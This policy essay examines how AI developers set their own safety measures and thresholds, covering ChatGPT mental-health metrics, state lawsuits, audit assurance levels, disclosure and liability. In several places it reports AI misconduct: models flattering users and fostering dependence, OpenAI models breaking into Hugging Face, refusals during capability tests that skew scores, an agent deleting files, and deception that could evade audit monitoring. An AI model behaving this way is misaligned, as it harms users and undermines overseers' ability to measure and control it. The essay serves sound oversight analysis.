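| Area | Fall in undesired answers in real use (estimate) | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated score on hard conversations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

All three columns show that the model improved. They don't show by how much, because they use different conversations and the clinicians compared the new model with an older one. The automated test measures agreement with OpenAI's taxonomies, and the clinicians themselves agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time.

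Some of this disagreement is about values. One clinician might want the chatbot to end a conversation about suicide quickly and give a hotline number, while another might worry that the person would feel rejected and stop talking to anyone. For emotional reliance, OpenAI had to distinguish "healthy engagement" from attachment that comes at the expense of relationships or obligations. A housebound person who talks to ChatGPT every evening could fit either description.

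#### The missing starting rate

To work out the remaining risk after a 65% fall, one needs to know the rate before the update. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It reported roughly 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Suppose each received one important answer. If 10% of those answers had been bad before the update, 3.5% would be bad after it, or 42,000 a week. If the earlier rate had been 1%, the figure would be 4,200 a week.

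OpenAI didn't publish the earlier rate. It published an error rate of 9% for self-harm and suicide on the hard test, but it chose the test's conversations because the model was likely to fail on them, and it warned that they don't represent normal use. It also warned that later measurements may not be comparable because its definitions will change.

OpenAI's disclosures were still useful, since few companies reveal that experts disagreed about their definition of success. OpenAI also promised to test future models for emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies before release. But it didn't publish a score below which it would withhold a model, so the tests could become routine without ever affecting a release.

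In a later update on conversations that become dangerous over time, OpenAI reported testing whether its new safety summaries made everyday chats worse. It found no meaningful difference in what users preferred. Checking for this side effect was sensible, but the test was again internal.

### The states sue

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also allege that users could easily get round some safeguards, and that OpenAI tested its products too little and made them flattering and humanlike to keep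 people dependent.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for young users, and said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the entire industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports that the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens that August, with stricter safeguards.

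Florida sued OpenAI in June, when a coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating the company (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI's AI development lacked adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI also faces many private suits.

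Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the eight states rely on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. To prove deception, a state can compare what OpenAI told parents with what it knew, without deciding what ChatGPT should say to a suicidal teenager. To rule on unfairness, a court would have to judge whether OpenAI's mitigations were adequate, because the federal definition, which many states follow, treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits.

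No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. They also can't establish how well the October 2025 measures worked, because a complaint includes the worst conversations but not the number of others. OpenAI's percentages have a similar gap because they omit the starting rate. The lawsuits may reveal the internal figures needed to connect the complaints with those percentages.

### Scope, measure, threshold or disclosure?

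Letting employers decide whether the law covered their tools did the most damage in New York. The city had chosen the measure and required publication, but employers could avoid both by deciding that their tools were exempt. This is harder to criticise than a lax threshold, because the employer publishes nothing and may be within its rights.

Temu and AliExpress had less room to choose their scope, because the DSA lists illegal content as a risk. Their choice of measure mattered more, and it was easier to correct because the Commission could gather its own evidence. In OpenAI's case, the main obstacle for outsiders was that they can't calculate the remaining risk without a figure that only OpenAI has, although they can disagree with its taxonomies.

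None of these cases has depended on a threshold so far, possibly because the earlier choices kept anyone from reaching the question of where to set one. If OpenAI announced that 1% of ChatGPT's answers to suicidal users were inadequate, people would immediately argue about whether 1% was tolerable.

It also matters who failed, because the remedies differ:

| Case | The organisation's own work | Outside enforcement |
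|---|---|---|
| New York hiring tools | Few published audits, though it is unclear how many employers owed one | The agency found one potential breach where state auditors found 17 |
| Temu | Relied on general information and underestimated the risk | Fine 19 months after proceedings began |
| AliExpress | Used one inadequate indicator and weak safeguards | Fine 28 months after proceedings began |
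| Meta's scam advertisements (preliminary) | Identified the risk but did not sufficiently reduce it | Preliminary findings 31 months after proceedings began |
| ChatGPT and mental health | Published improvements without the starting rate or a minimum score | Lawsuits pending |

Temu's problem was a failure of self-assessment, since the company could have bought and tested its own chargers. If the Commission confirms its findings, Meta's problem was different, because the company had identified the danger and a better list of risks wouldn't have helped. The Commission was slow in all three cases, and customers remained exposed while it investigated. Part of the delay came from giving companies a chance to respond, which they should have before a fine of this size.

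New York's agency failed to enforce the law when it missed potential breaches among companies it had already reviewed. The 373 employers without a visible audit mainly reflect a flaw in the law, which gave the agency no simple way to tell who was breaking it. Companies that published an audit may have done so mainly for appearance, like the symbolic compliance Edelman found in employment law, but the number of audits can't show whether they did.

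Because regulators investigate companies they suspect, these cases are better evidence of how self-assessment fails than of how often it does.

OpenAI will soon have to do its assessment under outside supervision. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). These duties include assessing and mitigating systemic risks, such as serious harm to users' mental well-being. An independent auditor must then give an opinion on OpenAI's work, probably starting from OpenAI's own definition of a good answer.

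## What could limit developers' discretion?

How much an outside check limits a developer depends on which choices the developer loses. In an audit, outsiders mainly take over the measuring. An auditor who starts from OpenAI's own definition of a good answer, for example, leaves OpenAI most of its discretion. Other proposals would require developers to disclose their choices, let public bodies or affected people make some of them, or give a court the final decision.

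### Auditors inside the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims, using confidential information as well as the public product. Many of its authors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. They also know from experience what testers don't get to see. Developers usually negotiate a separate confidential contract with each tester, and can influence the test's timing and scope and what the tester publishes.

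The proposed audits would cover the whole company. Suppose auditors test a chatbot and correctly find that its filter works well. The company's own engineers may be using a version without the filter, a large customer may have a version with looser rules, and the company may relax the public filter a month later, so the finding can't be treated as a judgment of the whole company. Auditors should therefore interview staff, read records of decisions and test the model with its safeguards removed. Each finding should also lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

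The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the system's inner workings, full safety cases, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
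| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Staffing is another limit. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier models.

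Auditors would largely choose how mitigations are measured, because they could define their own tests instead of confirming the company's. They would have less influence over what level of risk is acceptable, because the proposal has them assess a company against its own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. If none of these limits how often a filter may fail, the company still decides what failure rate is acceptable.

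### Who pays?

A company that pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, avoid depending on one client for much of their income, and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. Audits could instead be paid for by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these funding sources yet because there is little evidence on which works best, but AAL-3 requires that the money come from someone other than the audited company.

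Insurers have a good reason to want accurate results, but mainly about harms that lead to claims. An insurer would care more about a cyberattack that cost a hospital millions than about a slight disadvantage for women in hiring that nobody is likely to sue over.

Evidence from pollution control is encouraging. In an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits than auditors whom the plants chose and paid, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. However, the state had already set the limits, and a second inspector could measure the same chimney. Independent payment would make AI auditors more honest about whatever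 they can measure, but it would not give them a limit to apply.

AI evaluators still depend on developers for model access as well as fees. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the non-profit evaluator METR investigated. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR was biased, but few non-profits could have paid for that access themselves.

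### What governments and companies have tried

Outside audits had support well before this proposal. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce it effectively. However, the survey assumed that the law would require the measures and that competent regulators would oversee them, and much of the doubt is about whether those conditions will hold. Only about 8% of the respondents worked in industry.

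Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, these developers must hire an auditor every year from January 2028, publish a redacted report and send it to the state. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act. But the developer still describes its own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

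Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to use outside auditors when they signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. The accord also calls for internal checks and an independent board committee, but it creates no legal duties (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). An auditor could therefore start work before the company has written the standards it will be audited against, and the audits have no completion deadline.

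The accord doesn't define who may conduct an audit or what independence requires, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a critical gap. A firm could assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and might benefit from stricter rules on who may audit, but the accord is open to this abuse.

California has begun to set such requirements. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, with rules on their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

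Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calling this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators who share an office with the staff may find it harder to criticise them. Anthropic would also keep the right to redact sensitive information, though not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Rotating the evaluators regularly might reduce the risk of capture, and letting a regulator read the unredacted report would reduce the problem of redaction.

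A rigorous audit achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations. Of 179 findings about significant risks, 154 (86%) had no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, but outsiders can't tell which ones remain. A law could require companies to answer each finding in writing, much as the Digital Services Act requires platforms to document their response to an audit.

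### Making the choices visible

Outsiders may not notice that a developer has made a choice. GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused tasks when OpenAI tested its capabilities. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, considers this choice defensible, but objects that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a purely technical decision.

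How a developer counts refusals can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 37.5% if the developer leaves them out. If the developer's strongest safeguards apply at scores of 40% or more, the model triggers them only when refusals count as successes.

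Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps at which developers must make a value judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. For each step, the developer would state what it chose and why. It might have to explain what it counted as harmful, what made an evaluation conclusive, or when it decided it had tested enough. The AI Office wouldn't prescribe the answers, but it could compare them and question a developer whose choices differed from everyone else's.

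A mandatory disclosure form would take away only the developer's choice of what to disclose. A company could keep all its lax definitions, just as a New York employer can publish a poor impact ratio and still comply with the city's hiring law. It could also fill the form with sentences such as "we stopped testing when further tests seemed unlikely to change our conclusions". Martino Lena replies that the technology is moving too fast to expect fixed safety standards, and that critics need to see a judgement before they can contest it.

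That is a good argument for disclosure as a first step, though it would be more convincing if developers also had to report the results they would have got from the main alternatives. In the hacking example, a reader who saw 30%, 37.5% and 50% side by side would immediately understand how much the result depended on the choice.

The taxonomy would be part of the next revision of the EU Code of Practice, so it would cover developers of general-purpose models but not a company that sells a hiring tool built on one. An equivalent for hiring tools could be short. Providers might be asked to state which groups they compared, which measure of fairness they used, what gap between groups they accepted and whom they consulted.

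### Limits set by public bodies

A public body could go further and decide how much risk is acceptable. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 51 to 78% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that red lines set by a third party, with an immediate halt for any developer that crossed them, would effectively reduce risk. For most risks, this share was smaller than the share for audits.

A legislature has the best claim to set the tolerable level of risk, because that is a value judgement made on behalf of the public. A technical agency is better placed to choose the tests. For example, lawmakers might decide that access to a public chatbot should make novices hardly any more likely to build a biological weapon. The agency could then require that a skilled red team need at least 200 hours to get usable instructions out of the chatbot. The agency would have to justify that figure, rather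 than the company, which profits from a lower one.

One version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish criteria for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The commission would have written minimum standards based on existing legal requirements, and more demanding ones based on emerging best practice. The signed law provides for working groups that collect views on safety standards.

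A fixed limit can quickly become outdated. An early test for which models to regulate measured the computing power used for pre-training, the first stage of training. Brundage and colleagues note that later training and the computing power a model uses while answering have since become more important, so this measure is now a worse guide to what a model can do. The 200-hour rule could become less useful in the same way if attackers got AI tools that did 200 hours of work in an afternoon.

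Lawmakers could put only the tolerable level of harm into law and have the agency revise the tests on a fixed schedule. Britain's limits on the yearly risk of death from industrial hazards similarly don't specify how engineers should estimate that risk. Lawmakers could also require developers who meet the limit to keep making feasible improvements.

Public bodies can also set bad limits for political reasons. Their priorities can change easily with a government, as when the White House told NIST which harms to leave out of its framework. But voters and courts can at least see who weakened a public limit, while a company can often loosen its own criterion without giving outsiders a say.

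### Asking the people who bear the risk

Legislators represent everyone, including many people a particular system will never affect, so consultation can give more weight to those who will bear its risks. The people consulted can help decide which harms count, which of two errors is worse and how much of a harm is tolerable. For example, applicants who stammer might point out that a hiring tool's timed video interview puts them at a disadvantage that nobody on the product team had considered. They can't tell the provider whether its correction works, so the provider still has to test it.

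Participation can change a system considerably when the organisation lets people decide something. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a model of how they thought the food should be distributed, and an algorithm treated these models as votes. The researchers found that this made both the distribution and the process fairer. But the charity's participants broadly wanted the same thing, and a company might be less willing to accept an expensive result.

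Anthropic tried something similar in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and roughly half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. An experimental model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias in a standard test. When Anthropic released Claude 3 the next year, it said it had added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights. The exercise changed a commercial product, but Anthropic decided how much of the public's input to use.

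Governments can be just as selective. In 2019 and 2020, a convention of 150 randomly chosen French citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them.

Consultation can therefore make a decision look more legitimate without changing it. To prevent this, the developer could state in advance which decision the participants control, and publish its reasons whenever it doesn't follow their advice on other matters. It should also pay participants, since otherwise mainly people with spare time will take part. Participants should not have control over the rights of the people a system harms.

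### Reasonable care, judged afterwards

Liability leaves all five choices with the developer at first, but lets a court decide after a harm whether it took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in 1947. A precaution is one that a careful person would take if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and would prevent an attack that has a 1% yearly chance of causing $200 million in damage. The expected loss is $2 million, so a developer that left out the filter would be negligent by this test. Courts seldom have such neat figures and often rely on other evidence of what a careful company would have done.

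Following industry practice is evidence that a developer took reasonable care, but it isn't proof. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, writing of some precautions that "their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". An AI developer can likewise cite its compliance with an industry standard in its defence, but a court can still find the standard too weak.

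In a negligence lawsuit, either side can use a developer's own safety framework as evidence. A company that followed a careful framework can cite this as evidence of reasonable care. If it promised to test a model for four weeks and stopped after one, the injured person can argue that the company itself considered four weeks necessary. Many American courts allow such evidence but don't treat an internal policy as the legal duty, partly because that would penalize companies for promising more than the law requires. Developers still have a reason to promise little, as they do under California's safety law. Fixing a problem after an injury carries less legal risk, because federal courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

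#### Colorado changes its mind

Colorado nearly tested this approach on discrimination. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems, and the companies using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if it otherwise followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Both let an organisation set its own risk criteria, so a developer's judgement could have become part of its legal defence.

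Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and no longer requires risk management or impact assessments. The new act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Elon Musk's xAI, which had sued over the old act, signalled that it might try to block this one too. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix a violation.

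Reasonable care still matters in Colorado. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to use governance frameworks and standards to demonstrate it and manage their legal risks. People can still sue under the state's discrimination laws, and SB 26-189 divides liability according to fault. If a court found the developer of a hiring tool 70% responsible for $100,000 in damages and the employer 30%, the developer would owe $70,000. But developers generally aren't liable if the employer's use falls outside the intended uses described in the tool's documentation. A developer therefore has a reason to define the intended use narrowly, even if its salespeople describe broader uses to customers.

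Lawsuits come too late for the first victims, and many victims never learn that they have a case. Colorado's new law partly addresses the second problem. If a tool materially influences a decision to reject a job applicant, the employer must explain the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review where commercially reasonable. But a rejected woman still won't learn how the tool treated other women, which she may need to know to prove discrimination. And no lawsuit could make up for a catastrophe that killed thousands or cost more than the developer could pay.

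### Which proposals suit which harms?

Audits and public limits work best for functional risks such as weapons instructions and cyberattacks, because outsiders can repeat the tests and a limit would give auditors a standard to judge the results against, which they now lack. Liability also helps with smaller failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, where the victim notices the damage and the developer can afford to pay for it.

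For discrimination in hiring, someone has to choose a measure of fairness before auditors count who gets an interview. Applicants and legislators have a better claim to make that choice than an audit firm does. A public threshold could then apply to AI tools, as the four-fifths rule does to other selection procedures. Lawsuits can deal with cases that the threshold misses if rejected applicants can get the figures for the whole group.

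No measure of emotional dependence on chatbots or of manipulation is good enough yet to base a legal limit on. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence in the scope of their audits, but an auditor today would probably have to use the company's own definition. Disclosure and consultation can start without such a measure. Developers could publish their definitions and how often experts disagreed with them, and people who have relied on a chatbot in a crisis could help revise the definitions.

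Slow changes across society are even harder to link to a single company. Brundage and colleagues' proposal concentrates on harms they can link directly to a company's conduct, and it leaves out the gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI. A court would face the same difficulty in deciding whom to hold liable. To measure such effects, researchers would have to follow people for years as they switched between several companies' products. No single developer has the data for this, so a public body would probably have to collect it.
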